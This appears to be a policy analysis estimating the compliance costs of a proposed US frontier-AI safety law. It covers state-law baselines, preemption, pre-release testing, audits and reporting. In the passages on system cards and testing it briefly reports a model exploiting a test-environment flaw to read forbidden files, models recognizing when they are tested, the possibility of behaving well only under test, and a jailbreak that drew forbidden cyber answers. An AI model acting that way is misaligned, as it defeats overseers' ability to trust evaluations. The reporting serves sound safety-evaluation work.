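As of late 2026, state law is the most solid part of the AI baseline. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate frontier model developers. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three as very similar, except that only Illinois requires outside audits. A developer is unlikely to build a separate safety program for each state. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the laws amount to a de facto national standard, because developers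 will offer their models both in those states and everywhere else.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the state laws with the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Much of the draft's language remains in the FRONTIER Act, so the comparison is a good guide to which of the bill's duties are new.

| FRONTIER Act duty | Closest existing duty or practice | What would be new |
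|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All three state laws; EU code of practice; companies' own frameworks | Federal minimum requirements, not yet written |
| Transparency report | All three state laws; reports that companies publish with new models | Machine-readable format |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 15 days in California | Shorter deadline than California's; some incidents that cause no injury |
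| Summaries of risks from internal use | California | Reports to the federal government |
| Yearly compliance audit | Illinois, from 2028 | Audits of developers that the Illinois law does not cover |
| Registration | Ownership filings in New York and Illinois | Federal filing and fee |
| IVO assessments, reports and replies | None | Everything |
| Emergency orders | None | Everything |

The summaries of internal risks are not entirely new, because SB 53 already requires large developers to send California one every three months. The Future of Privacy Forum nonetheless describes them as an addition to state law.

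IVO assessments are the largest addition. Illinois's audits are the most similar, but auditors there check compliance, and the state has no system for licensing them. Virginia passed a law in 2026 to study such a system. Since no company now pays a licensed organization to judge whether its safeguards are good enough, B for the IVO contract is zero. But some of the work behind the assessments is not new, because the staff who prepare test results for an auditor could give the same results to an IVO.

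State law is also a weaker baseline for smaller developers. California's SB 53 applies its heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, while the revenue minimum for the FRONTIER Act's large tier is $50 million over three years. A laboratory that had earned $150 million and spent $2 billion on AI over those three years would have to write a framework under the federal bill but not under SB 53. Unless it already had a framework by choice, the full cost of writing one would count.

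### The Illinois start date

The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later. If Congress adopted the FRONTIER Act in July 2027, the Illinois law would be in effect but would not yet have required any developer to hire an auditor.

Suppose an Illinois audit would cost a company $4 million a year, and a federal audit that also satisfied Illinois would cost $5 million. CBO would put the cost of the federal requirement at $1 million a year if its baseline included the Illinois audit, but at $5 million if it left that audit out because the Illinois requirement had not yet taken effect.

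The lower figure fits the statute better. The statute excludes what firms "would spend" to comply with laws in effect when the mandate is adopted, and a large developer would spend money to comply with this existing law from 2028. The statute doesn't require every duty in an existing law to have started by the time the mandate is adopted.

### European rules

The baseline clause lists federal, state, local and tribal laws, but not foreign ones. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and they can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Developers of the most powerful models who sign the code's safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, evaluate their models, bring in outside evaluators in many cases and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

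A strict reader could argue that Congress left out foreign law on purpose, so CBO should count the cost of any test that only Europe now requires. But suppose an American company already spent $8 million a year on outside evaluations to satisfy the EU, and the same evaluations satisfied the FRONTIER Act. CBO would then report a cost of $8 million even though the Act would not increase the company's spending.

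The clause on business activities provides a better basis for including the evaluations in the baseline. Selling AI models in Europe is a business activity, and the clause applies regardless of why a firm carries out an activity, so CBO could treat the evaluations as existing practice. A model's ability to help with a cyberattack does not vary by country, so most of the testing should be reusable in the United States. The paperwork will be less reusable, because an EU report would not necessarily contain everything that American rules require.

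### Company promises and voluntary government testing

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published safety frameworks before any state required one. Some developers also let the government test their models. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with what is now the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June 2026, a White House executive order set up a voluntary process for sharing certain frontier models with the government before release.

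CAISI's tests overlap with only a small part of what the FRONTIER Act requires. A large developer's framework must cover how the developer uses third parties to assess risk, and government testers might help with that. They would not replace the hired auditor or the licensed IVO.

They are much closer to the government testing that S. 2938 would require. If a company already had ten employees helping government testers, their pay would belong in the baseline. Handing over training data or model weights would still count as a cost of the bill if the company did not already share them.

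A voluntary program may not last, though. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until such a bill passes, an administration could close the center or change its work without Congress's approval.

Companies can change their own policies even more easily. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Continuing to test would be most expensive in that situation, because each week of testing would give the rival another week's lead.

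### How firm is a voluntary baseline?

A hypothetical developer already spends $30 million a year on testing, and a bill requires work that costs $36 million. If the developer would certainly have kept its program at the same size without the bill, only the additional $6 million counts.

Now suppose that without the bill it would have kept the whole program with probability *p* and otherwise stopped testing altogether. In millions of dollars, the expected baseline is then 30*p* and the expected cost is 36 − 30*p*.

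| Chance of keeping the program | Expected baseline | Cost that counts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $30 million | $6 million |
| 90% | $27 million | $9 million |
| 50% | $15 million | $21 million |
| 0% | $0 | $36 million |

Even a small yearly chance that the developer will drop the program adds up over CBO's five-year window. If that chance were 10 percent, the program would have about a 59 percent chance of still running in the fifth year. The expected cost in that year would be $18.3 million, about three times the figure for a program that was certain to survive. Costs need to exceed the threshold in only one year, so an analyst who checked only the first year could miss a later one in which they do.

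The baseline could also grow, because AI companies might expand their testing as their models become more capable. If this developer would have spent $40 million by the third year anyway, the bill would cost it nothing in that year. The statute allows for this growth because, although the activity must exist when Congress adopts the mandate, the baseline amount is a forecast of what firms "would spend".

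CBO has no good way to find *p*. It could ask the companies, but those that oppose the bill have reason to call their testing programs uncertain, and those that want to reassure customers have reason to call them permanent. An estimate based only on current spending would in effect set *p* at 100 percent, so a range would better reflect the uncertainty.

The $36 million is uncertain too. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could weaken its framework as long as it published a justification within 30 days and still met the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. CBO must assume that firms take reasonable steps to limit their costs, and one such step would be to promise no more than the minimum. If the minimum turned out to require only $25 million of testing, a developer that would have kept spending $30 million would face no added cost. Very large developers would have less room to weaken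 their frameworks, because an IVO would also judge whether the framework was adequate.

### Why early adopters make a law look cheap

If companies take up testing before Congress requires it, the later mandate will have a low direct cost. If Congress had passed the illustrative bill before the developer ran any tests, the direct cost would have been $36 million a year. If the developer first builds a $30 million program under pressure from customers, states and its own staff, the same bill costs $6 million. The developer does the same testing in both cases, but no UMRA statement includes the $30 million, because UMRA covers neither state laws nor voluntary programs.

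Some of that voluntary work may be a response to the bill. A company that expects a federal law in 2027 might hire testers in 2026 to prepare, and their salaries would be part of the baseline by the time Congress votes.

It makes sense for the statute to count only added costs, because members are voting on one bill and need to know what it would add to what companies already do. The figure is misleading only when someone presents it as the full cost of AI safety testing. A supporter who told voters that testing frontier models costs each company $6 million a year would understate the cost by a factor of six.

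The baseline also limits the benefits supporters can claim. If developers would have done nearly all the required testing anyway, the testing duty costs little but also adds little testing. Its main value is then to stop companies from cutting back later. That could be worth a lot, particularly in a race between rivals, but if companies would otherwise cut back, the duty also costs more. Supporters must therefore make the same assumption about whether companies will keep their promises when estimating both costs and benefits.

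### What preemption would save

Spending under the state laws would belong in the baseline even if the FRONTIER Act preempted those laws, because they would be in effect when Congress adopted the bill. The estimated cost of the federal framework requirement could therefore be low because of state laws that the bill would override.

Whether preemption saves anything more depends on how much the duties overlap. In the audit example above, a single $5 million audit satisfied both governments. The company's spending would rise from $4 million to $5 million with or without preemption, so $1 million would count either way. If the audits had nothing in common, the company would pay $9 million for both. Preemption would let it drop the Illinois audit and pay only $5 million, reducing the added cost from $5 million to $1 million.

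An analyst could easily subtract the Illinois audit twice, once as part of the baseline and again as a saving from preemption, and get a cost of minus $3 million. Comparing the company's total audit spending before and after the bill avoids this error.

The overlap is large, so the savings would probably be modest, coming mainly from eliminating duplicated reports and differences between the states' rules. Some state duties would also remain in force. For example, the whistleblower protections in California and Illinois don't clearly fall under any subject the preemption clause covers. It is unclear whether the clause would preempt the ownership filings in New York and Illinois, so a developer might have to file with both states and the federal government.

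A larger doubt is whether the clause's phrase "new substantive obligations" covers existing state laws. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says in its summary that the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But a court could read "new" to mean obligations that states create after the federal law passes. The three existing laws would then stay in force, and preemption would save companies nothing on them. CBO would have to choose a reading or explain that the savings were uncertain.

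Supporters also hope to prevent future state laws. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters contrasts the bill's uniform standards with a fifty-state patchwork. Avoiding dozens of different audit rules could be worth far more to developers than relief from three similar laws. CBO would have trouble counting that benefit, because the baseline covers laws in effect at adoption, and nobody knows which other states would act or what they would require.

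The savings that CBO could count would last through the five-year window because the FRONTIER Act's preemption of state laws has no end date. The June draft would have preempted those laws for only three years, after which companies could have faced both state and federal duties again. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticized the FRONTIER Act's open-ended preemption for permanently restricting what states can do.

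## The cost of testing a frontier model before release

The $36 million testing program in the baseline example was hypothetical, and real costs vary widely. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running a cheap model on 338 scientific programming problems can cost 12 cents. At the other extreme, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, has £66 million a year, or about $89 million. To price a testing mandate, CBO would need the cost per release and the number of releases per year.

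### What a developer pays for

Running the model is the easiest part to price. AI companies charge for access by the token, which is a word or piece of a word, and they charge more for tokens that a model writes than for tokens it reads. If a test has *n* tasks and the model attempts each one *k* times, then:

**Computing cost = n × k × (tokens read × reading price + tokens written × writing price)**

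In *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks), each agent made about 1,000 attempts, reading an average of roughly 100,000 tokens and writing 50,000 per attempt. Hugging Face lists prices per million tokens of $0.10 for reading and $0.40 for writing with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and $15 and $75 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. At those prices, the same test would cost about $30 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $5,250 with Claude Opus 4.1.

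A developer testing its own model pays for chips and electricity rather than the list price, so public cost figures probably overstate its computing bill. The developer may also have to give outside testers model access and tokens. Several developers have provided both to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

Staff cost more than computing in most serious testing. Employees have to write the tests and then get the model to perform at its best, because a dangerous ability may appear only when the model has the right tools and instructions. They also have to review the model's work. The think tank IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was flawed. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee in a government testing center at about $350,000 a year,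 and the best people at AI companies cost more.

Some tests also need human experts for comparison, because a model's score on a hard research task means little without knowing how well a person would do. METR's RE-Bench, which tests skill at AI research, includes 71 attempts by experts. If each attempt lasted the full eight hours allowed, the total would be 568 hours. At IFP's staff rate of about $168 an hour, the experts' time for this one benchmark would cost about $96,000.

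Secure facilities matter when testers handle classified information or unreleased model weights. The Federation of American Scientists proposal *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an enlarged government center with its own high-security computing would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up. Developers in the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers already have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights, so most would not need to build such a facility to comply.

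Finally, a developer may have to run the same test many times, because the model changes during training and a fix made after one round of testing can require another round. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a single method that drew forbidden answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). After fixing such a flaw, a developer has to try the attack again and should also check that the model still answers legitimate security questions.

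### Measured prices

The most useful public cost figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many agents through the same tests and records what each run costs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, which is $1.84 an attempt, or about $4,400 a model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of roughly $800 for running one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks. The mean works out higher, at about $1,500, because a few expensive combinations of model and software account for much of the spending.

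Other research groups have also published their costs. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites more than $2,200 for one pass through a programming benchmark with the most expensive of three frontier models. In *FutureSim* (2026), agents work through a long replay of world events, and each run costs $50 to $150 on cheaper models. The experiments in *ORBIT* (2026), which studies the safety of groups of agents, cost $7,974 in total. The most expensive of these projects is *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), in which researchers tried to make tests of a model's behavior look more like ordinary use.

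| Source | What the money bought | Price |
|---|---|---|
| *FutureSim* | One long simulation with a cheaper model | $50–$150 |
| *Risky-Bench* | Safety test of seven agents | About $1,500 |
| *EarlyEval* | One pass through a programming benchmark | Over $2,200 |
| Hugging Face | One run of GAIA, a test of general assistants | $7.80–$2,829 |
| *ORBIT* | All experiments on groups of agents | $7,974 |
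| Hugging Face | One agent trying to replicate 20 AI papers (PaperBench) | About $9,500 |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Nine models on nine benchmarks | About $40,000 |
| *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* | Experiments on realistic behavior tests | About $160,000 |

These figures leave out the researchers' pay, and some are rough. The token counts and prices listed in *Risky-Bench* imply a total of about $2,400, not $1,500.

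Much of the variation in cost comes from task length. A model answers a multiple-choice question in one step, while an agent replicating a paper may work for twelve hours on a rented chip, and a second model must then grade the result. Methods for reducing the computing needed also save less on long tasks. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the computing for question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 without changing how models rank. For agent tests, the best reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5.

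Spending more does not reliably produce a better test. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40 percent of the tasks at a cost of $1,577, while one built on GPT-5 completed 42 percent for $171. CBO therefore could not judge from a developer's budget whether its testing met a federal standard.

Most published prices also cover only one attempt at each task, but an agent's results can vary between attempts. On a customer-service benchmark, the success rate fell from 60 percent on one run to 25 percent when the agent had to succeed in all eight. For a dangerous task, it matters whether the agent succeeds at least once, because an attacker who can try eight times needs only one success. Both measures require repeated runs, and running everything eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

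### Trials with people

Few public prices exist for biological and cyber trials with human participants or for paid red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. An estimate therefore has to start from the hours of work these tests require.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model helps people with some biology training plan a dangerous experiment. It recruits 60 of them, gives the model to half and only ordinary internet access to the rest, and pays each $60 an hour for 40 hours, or $144,000 in total. Ten specialists who spend two weeks attacking the model at $200 an hour add $160,000. The expert comparison above adds $96,000, and laboratory space, supervision and grading add $100,000, bringing the cost of the evaluation to $500,000.

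The cost of a trial can rise quickly when the developer needs more precise results. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many participants, so a developer that wanted to detect a smaller effect might need 240 people, whose pay alone would be $576,000. All the figures in this example are assumptions, and a trial involving real laboratory work could cost much more.

### What a release now involves

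When developers release a major model, they publish a system card, which is a report on how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model released with two levels of safeguards. It is about 210 pages long and covers seven areas, including biological and chemical weapons, hacking, the model's own tendency to misbehave, and its general capabilities. The biological tests are partly automated and partly run by people.

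Much of this work falls outside the FRONTIER Act. Dozens of the tests measure how well the model writes software, reads charts or answers medical questions, and Anthropic would run those anyway to sell its product. The parts on catastrophic risk policy, hacking and alignment take up about 95 pages. Counting a company's whole evaluation budget as the cost of the mandate would overstate that cost considerably.

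Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. METR examined how far the model could automate AI research. Another outside partner caught the model exploiting a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, but someone still had to investigate and document it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, describes a simulation that used more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 an attempt, a simulation of that size would cost about $100,000. Several outsiders also tested Astra:

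- Gray Swan, a security company, tried to slip it malicious instructions.
- Irregular, another security company, had it look for flaws in real software and hardware (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).
- Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, checked how often it recognized that it was in a test.
- AISI ran simulated attacks on software supply chains, according to Forkast.

How long all this takes depends mostly on the people. Kapoor and colleagues cut the time for a set of agent tests from weeks to hours by running them on hundreds of machines at once. A trial in which each participant works 40 hours can't be shortened that way, and neither can the recruiting before it or the grading afterward. (Revenue that a developer loses while it waits is a separate cost.)

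### What testing organizations spend

The budgets of outside evaluators offer a check on these prices, since they include salaries.

AISI's £66 million budget pays for more than 100 technical staff as well as policy work and research. That is up to $890,000 per technical employee, far above IFP's $350,000, because so much of the budget goes to other things. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

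Its American counterpart, CAISI, is much smaller and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center gets $10 million a year and has no permanent leader. IFP's $15 million figure also includes part of a temporary federal loan. IFP calculates that the center would need $26 million a year for basic work and $84 million to do everything the administration's AI plan assigns to it.

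In the $84 million version of IFP's estimate, developing evaluations and standards would cost $24.6 million, and monitoring the field and running evaluations would cost $13.7 million. Building good tests may therefore cost more than running them. Computing would add only 8 percent to the cost of personnel and overhead.

METR depends on donations. It was due to receive about $17 million from a philanthropic project in 2024, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). When donors or taxpayers fund an outside test, the developer pays only for its own staff time and computing, and only those costs would count toward UMRA's private-sector total. If a federal law increased demand for outside testers, some might start charging developers, and the same tests would then add more to that total.

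### Low, middle and high figures

Here is a range for one release, before subtracting anything the developer already does.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $36,000 | $270,000 | $1.1 million | Measured prices, scaled up |
| Staff | $67,000 | $1.2 million | $6.7 million | IFP's pay estimate, assumed hours |
| Participants and outside experts | $0 | $500,000 | $2 million | Assumed |
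| **Total** | **About $100,000** | **About $2 million** | **About $10 million** | |

The low figure is for an update no more capable than the developer's best existing model. Five employees spend two weeks rerunning automated tests. The computing cost is the leaderboard's cost of $4,400 per model, multiplied by eight to cover repeated runs.

The middle figure is for a new flagship model, with 30 employees working for six weeks. The computing cost now includes $76,000 for eight runs of PaperBench, plus behavior tests on the scale of the $160,000 realism project. The human trial, expert comparison and red-teaming from the example above make up the $500,000.

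The high figure is for a model that might be the first to give real help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. The developer tests four versions during training, which quadruples the computing cost, and also spends four times as much on participants and outside experts. Fifty employees work for ten weeks, and their pay is set at twice IFP's rate to reflect salaries at AI companies.

The total depends mostly on the staffing assumptions. If the middle case needed 60 employees instead of 30, its total would rise to $3.2 million, while doubling every computing price would add only $270,000. CBO could learn more by asking developers how many people work on a release than by collecting benchmark prices.

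None of the three figures includes the cost of building a full set of tests from scratch. A developer that had no tests and hired 20 people for a year to write them would spend $7 million at IFP's rate. The largest developers have already built their tests, so this cost would fall mainly on companies that had recently grown into the FRONTIER Act's large tier.

### Is testing getting cheaper?

Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of ability is falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. At that rate, a performance that costs $1,000 today might cost between $1 and $111 a year from now.

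Falling token prices help only so much, because a pre-release test uses the newest model at today's price. Cottier estimates that thorough evaluation costs millions of dollars a year, even though the abilities it measures will soon be cheap for everyone. The history of public benchmarks supports him. By Hugging Face's account, Stanford researchers spent about $100,000 in 2022 testing 30 models on a broad set of questions, or about $3,300 a model. Three years later, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost $4,400 a model, with much cheaper tokens but much longer tasks.

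Automation can replace some staff time. OpenAI now uses AI attackers to write many of the prompts it uses to try to break its own models. Researchers have also found ways to run fewer or shorter tests. *EarlyEval* uses software to predict whether an agent will succeed and stop the run early. Another method keeps only tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents could do.

Both methods work well for ranking models but poorly for safety testing. A dangerous ability may first show up as one late success on a task that every earlier model failed. Stopping early could miss that success, and a filter for medium difficulty would have removed the task.

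Developers keep having to replace tests that have become too easy. OpenAI dropped two of its older tests for malicious instructions because recent models nearly always pass them, and Astra now scores 99.99 percent on a newer one. Anthropic treated its test of automated influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because the model's scores had apparently reached the ceiling. Astra solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges, but its success rate on the easy ones was 63 percent, up from 14 percent one model generation earlier.

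It is also getting harder to know when a test is complete. METR (2026) notes that evaluators commonly raise the spending limit until a model's score levels off. If the score keeps rising with more computing, there is no natural stopping point, and the developer has to decide how much an attacker might spend.

Testing costs more when models can recognize tests. Apollo Research found signs of such recognition in 41.1 percent of samples from Astra at a high reasoning setting. A dangerous model could pass by behaving well only when it suspects it is being tested, so testers have to make their scenarios more convincing. In the realism project, checking whether the scenarios resembled real use cost about as much as running them, and early trials added $32,000 to the $160,000 bill.

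Retesting a minor update will probably get cheaper over CBO's five-year window, while testing a new flagship model will probably get more expensive. Computing prices are falling, but computing is a small part of the cost of testing a flagship. Most of the money goes to people, who have to invent harder and more realistic tests for each generation.

### How many releases a year

Anthropic's 2026 releases show how often a leading developer might have to test. Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April. Cards for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 followed, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came in June, Sonnet 5 on June 30, Opus 5 on July 24, and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. If each Fable and Mythos pair counts as one model, Anthropic made seven releases in about five months, or roughly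 15 a year.

The models did not all need the same testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 reports that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5. Anthropic still tested both under its risk policy.

It can be hard to say what counts as a release at OpenAI. The company added two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's card on September 22. A week later it added dots, agents that run continuously and use Astra. Dots may not involve a new model, but a model that acts around the clock could cause harm that tests of shorter tasks would miss.

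The FRONTIER Act's treatment of substantial modifications could therefore change the cost substantially. If a developer made 15 releases a year and one needed testing at the high level, three at the middle and eleven at the low, it would spend about $17 million on testing. If federal rules or the developer's own framework required at least the middle level for every release, testing the same 15 would cost $38 million.

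## The cost of outside audits and reporting

Besides testing their models, developers under the FRONTIER Act would have to write reports and pay outsiders to check their work. Most of that cost is people's time, and governments have a standard way to price it:

**Cost = number of firms × hours per firm × hourly wage + outside fees**

The hardest part of calculating the cost of outside audits and reporting is estimating the hours, because this must be done before anyone has done the work.

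### California's privacy rules

In August 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) used this method to analyze a package of draft rules, one of which would require businesses to assess the risks of handling personal information. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart 2025) explains how the agency's economists estimated the cost of that rule. After talking to people in the industry, they assumed each firm would spend 120 hours on it in the first year. They valued each hour at $56.40, the simple average of the hourly wages of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61). The first-year cost would therefore be $6,768 per firm.

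The economists expected each later year to cost 15 to 30 percent as much as the first, or $1,015 to $2,030 per firm. They calculated first-year totals assuming that a quarter, half or all of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law would comply, and averaged the three to get $207 million. Rinehart objects to the averaging, arguing that an estimate for a rule meant to cover every business should assume that every business complies. This dispute matters less for frontier AI because the firms are few and easy to list.

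The hourly wage affects the cost more. Rinehart points out that many small firms would hire a consultant at about $148 an hour, which raises the cost of 120 hours of work to $17,760. At $168 an hour, the rate implied by IFP's pay estimate for technical staff, the same work would cost about $20,000.

Rinehart's own ten-year totals are less reliable and look about ten times too high. He uses the state's numbers to value the risk assessment rule at $4 billion to $7 billion. But $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each of the next nine add up to between $486 million and $765 million, even before discounting.

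The most expensive part of the package was a yearly cybersecurity audit, at about $2 billion in the first year. CPPA (2024) expected 25,167 California businesses to need one, so the average first-year cost is roughly $80,000 per business. That average falls to between $12,000 and $24,000 a year afterward.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the rules, hired two consultants to review these numbers. Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, argue that the wages leave out benefits and overtime, which add 30 percent or more. They also think $150 an hour is too little for an outside cybersecurity auditor at a company with sales of $100 million to $1 billion. Their point about benefits is sound, and CBO should use the full cost of employing someone. They also object that the state left out companies based elsewhere, but a federal estimate would not have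 this problem because UMRA covers firms across the United States.

Genest and Williams also accuse the state of using two baselines. It assumed that existing law already required most of the risk assessment work when it counted costs, but credited the new rules with large savings from reduced cybercrime when it counted benefits. An analyst of an AI bill could easily make the same mistake with voluntary safety testing.

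The figures are based on an earlier draft of the rules. The agency narrowed the rules' scope in May 2025 and approved the narrower version in July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). The first audit reports are not due until April 2028, and the smallest businesses have until 2030 (CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025)). Nobody can yet compare the $80,000 with what firms actually pay.

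The European Union's AI Act set off a similar argument about baselines. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used figures from a study for the European Commission to estimate that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies who had worked on that study replied that the estimate misused a worst-case figure that applies only to companies not already doing any of the required work. The dispute was about the cost of rules for "high-risk" systems such as hiring software, not frontier models. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later.

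### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The closest federal precedent for the FRONTIER Act's reports is a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in September 2024. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) would have required American companies to notify BIS every quarter if they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations within six months or were acquiring a very large computing cluster.

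BIS would then have sent the company questions about its training plans, its cybersecurity, who held the model weights and its red-teaming results. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to answer any follow-up questions.

BIS estimated that the requirements would take 5,000 hours a year for all the companies together. It put the number of companies at "between zero and 15" and gave no dollar figure. Dividing 5,000 by 15 gives about 333 hours per company, and later debate focused on that figure.

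Three trade groups told BIS that the estimate of 333 hours was too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and wrote that each report would need input from the teams that run the computers, build the models, test them, forecast demand and handle legal questions. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, said it "vastly underestimates" the time. SIIA (2024), a software industry group, made the same complaint. Rinehart reports that TechNet, a technology trade group, also thought the figure was significantly too low.

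These objections deserve some weight because BIS had already sent leading developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, so some companies knew what answering its questions involved. But the Chamber, CCIA and SIIA all wanted less frequent reports, and none offered its own estimate of the hours. In its submission, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute wanted the quarterly reports to cover more.

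Part of the disagreement may come from how the 5,000 hours are divided among companies. The Chamber called 333 hours the maximum per company, but it is the lowest average that the BIS figures allow. If only five companies had to report, the average would be 1,000 hours.

The sums are small by UMRA's standard. At $168 an hour, 5,000 hours cost $840,000. If BIS's estimate was too low by a factor of ten, the total would be $8.4 million, or about 4 percent of the 2026 threshold. The highest outside figure in Rinehart's account comes from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who guessed that each developer would spend $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At the top of that range, fifteen developers would spend $12.2 million a year.

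The proposed rule was never finalized. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, as FEDweek's *White House Pushes Change of Direction in AI Policies* reports, and FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* lists no final rule. The rule would have produced a record of how long such reports take, which CBO could have used to estimate the cost of the FRONTIER Act.

Without that record, a reasonable range for one large developer's yearly reporting cost is $56,000 (333 hours at $168 an hour) to $1.1 million (ten times the hours at twice the rate). A middle estimate of 1,000 hours at $168 an hour comes to $168,000. Much of this cost would fall within the baseline, since California already requires quarterly summaries of internal risks and developers already publish long system cards. A serious incident could take far more time in the year it happened, but most of that time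 would go to investigating and repairing the damage, which the developer would have to do anyway.

### Three chatbots as compliance officers

Rinehart also used language models to estimate the hours. He told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a regulated company and asked each how long it would take to comply with the BIS rule and two of the California rules.

| Rule, first year | Official hours | ChatGPT | Grok and Claude |
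|---|---|---|---|
| BIS reports | 333 | 280 | 380 (Grok), 1,140 (Claude) |
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |

Rinehart concludes that the chatbots consistently predicted much higher costs than the official sources, and suggests that governments systematically underestimate costs. His first-year results don't show a consistent gap. For the BIS rule, ChatGPT's estimate was below the official figure, Grok's was 14 percent above it, and only Claude's was much higher. The pattern is clearer for later years, where all three chatbots' estimates of the time required by California's rules were higher than the state's.

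Even full agreement among the three models would have been weak evidence, because none of them had timesheet data to work from. They were trained on much of the same public text, which may have included the official estimates and the industry's complaints about them. All three were also given the role of a compliance officer, who has reasons to think compliance takes a lot of work.

If three estimates have errors of similar size, averaging them cuts the typical error by about 42 percent when the errors are independent, but by only about 7 percent when the correlation between them is 0.8. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all three share.

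The research that inspired Rinehart used language models to imitate 1,052 real people, based on long interviews with each, but he simulated compliance officers without any interviews. He calls his estimates "heroic" and offers them as a gut check. Newer models would probably break the work into more realistic tasks, but they would still need data on how long those tasks take. CBO would do better to ask the companies that answered the January 2024 survey how many hours they spent on it.

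### What a yearly audit would cost

Auditors under the FRONTIER Act would have to judge whether a developer had substantially complied with its safety framework, explain any material departures from it, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have real authority. The lead auditor would sign the report. The developer would have to give the auditors access to records, staff and systems, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

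Financial and security audits are the obvious comparisons. The largest public companies pay their financial auditors tens of millions of dollars a year, but those auditors examine accounts from hundreds of offices and subsidiaries. The California cybersecurity audit costs about $80,000 and is closer in subject to a frontier AI audit, but it covers mostly ordinary businesses with ordinary computer systems. A frontier AI audit should cost something between the two, because it covers a single safety program but requires auditors with rare expertise, who have few settled standards to follow.

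The figures below are for one developer in one year. The auditors' hours and rates are assumptions.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' hours | 800 | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Hourly rate | $250 | $400 | $600 |
| Audit fee | $200,000 | $1 million | $4.5 million |
| Developer's staff time | $67,000 | $210,000 | $2.5 million |
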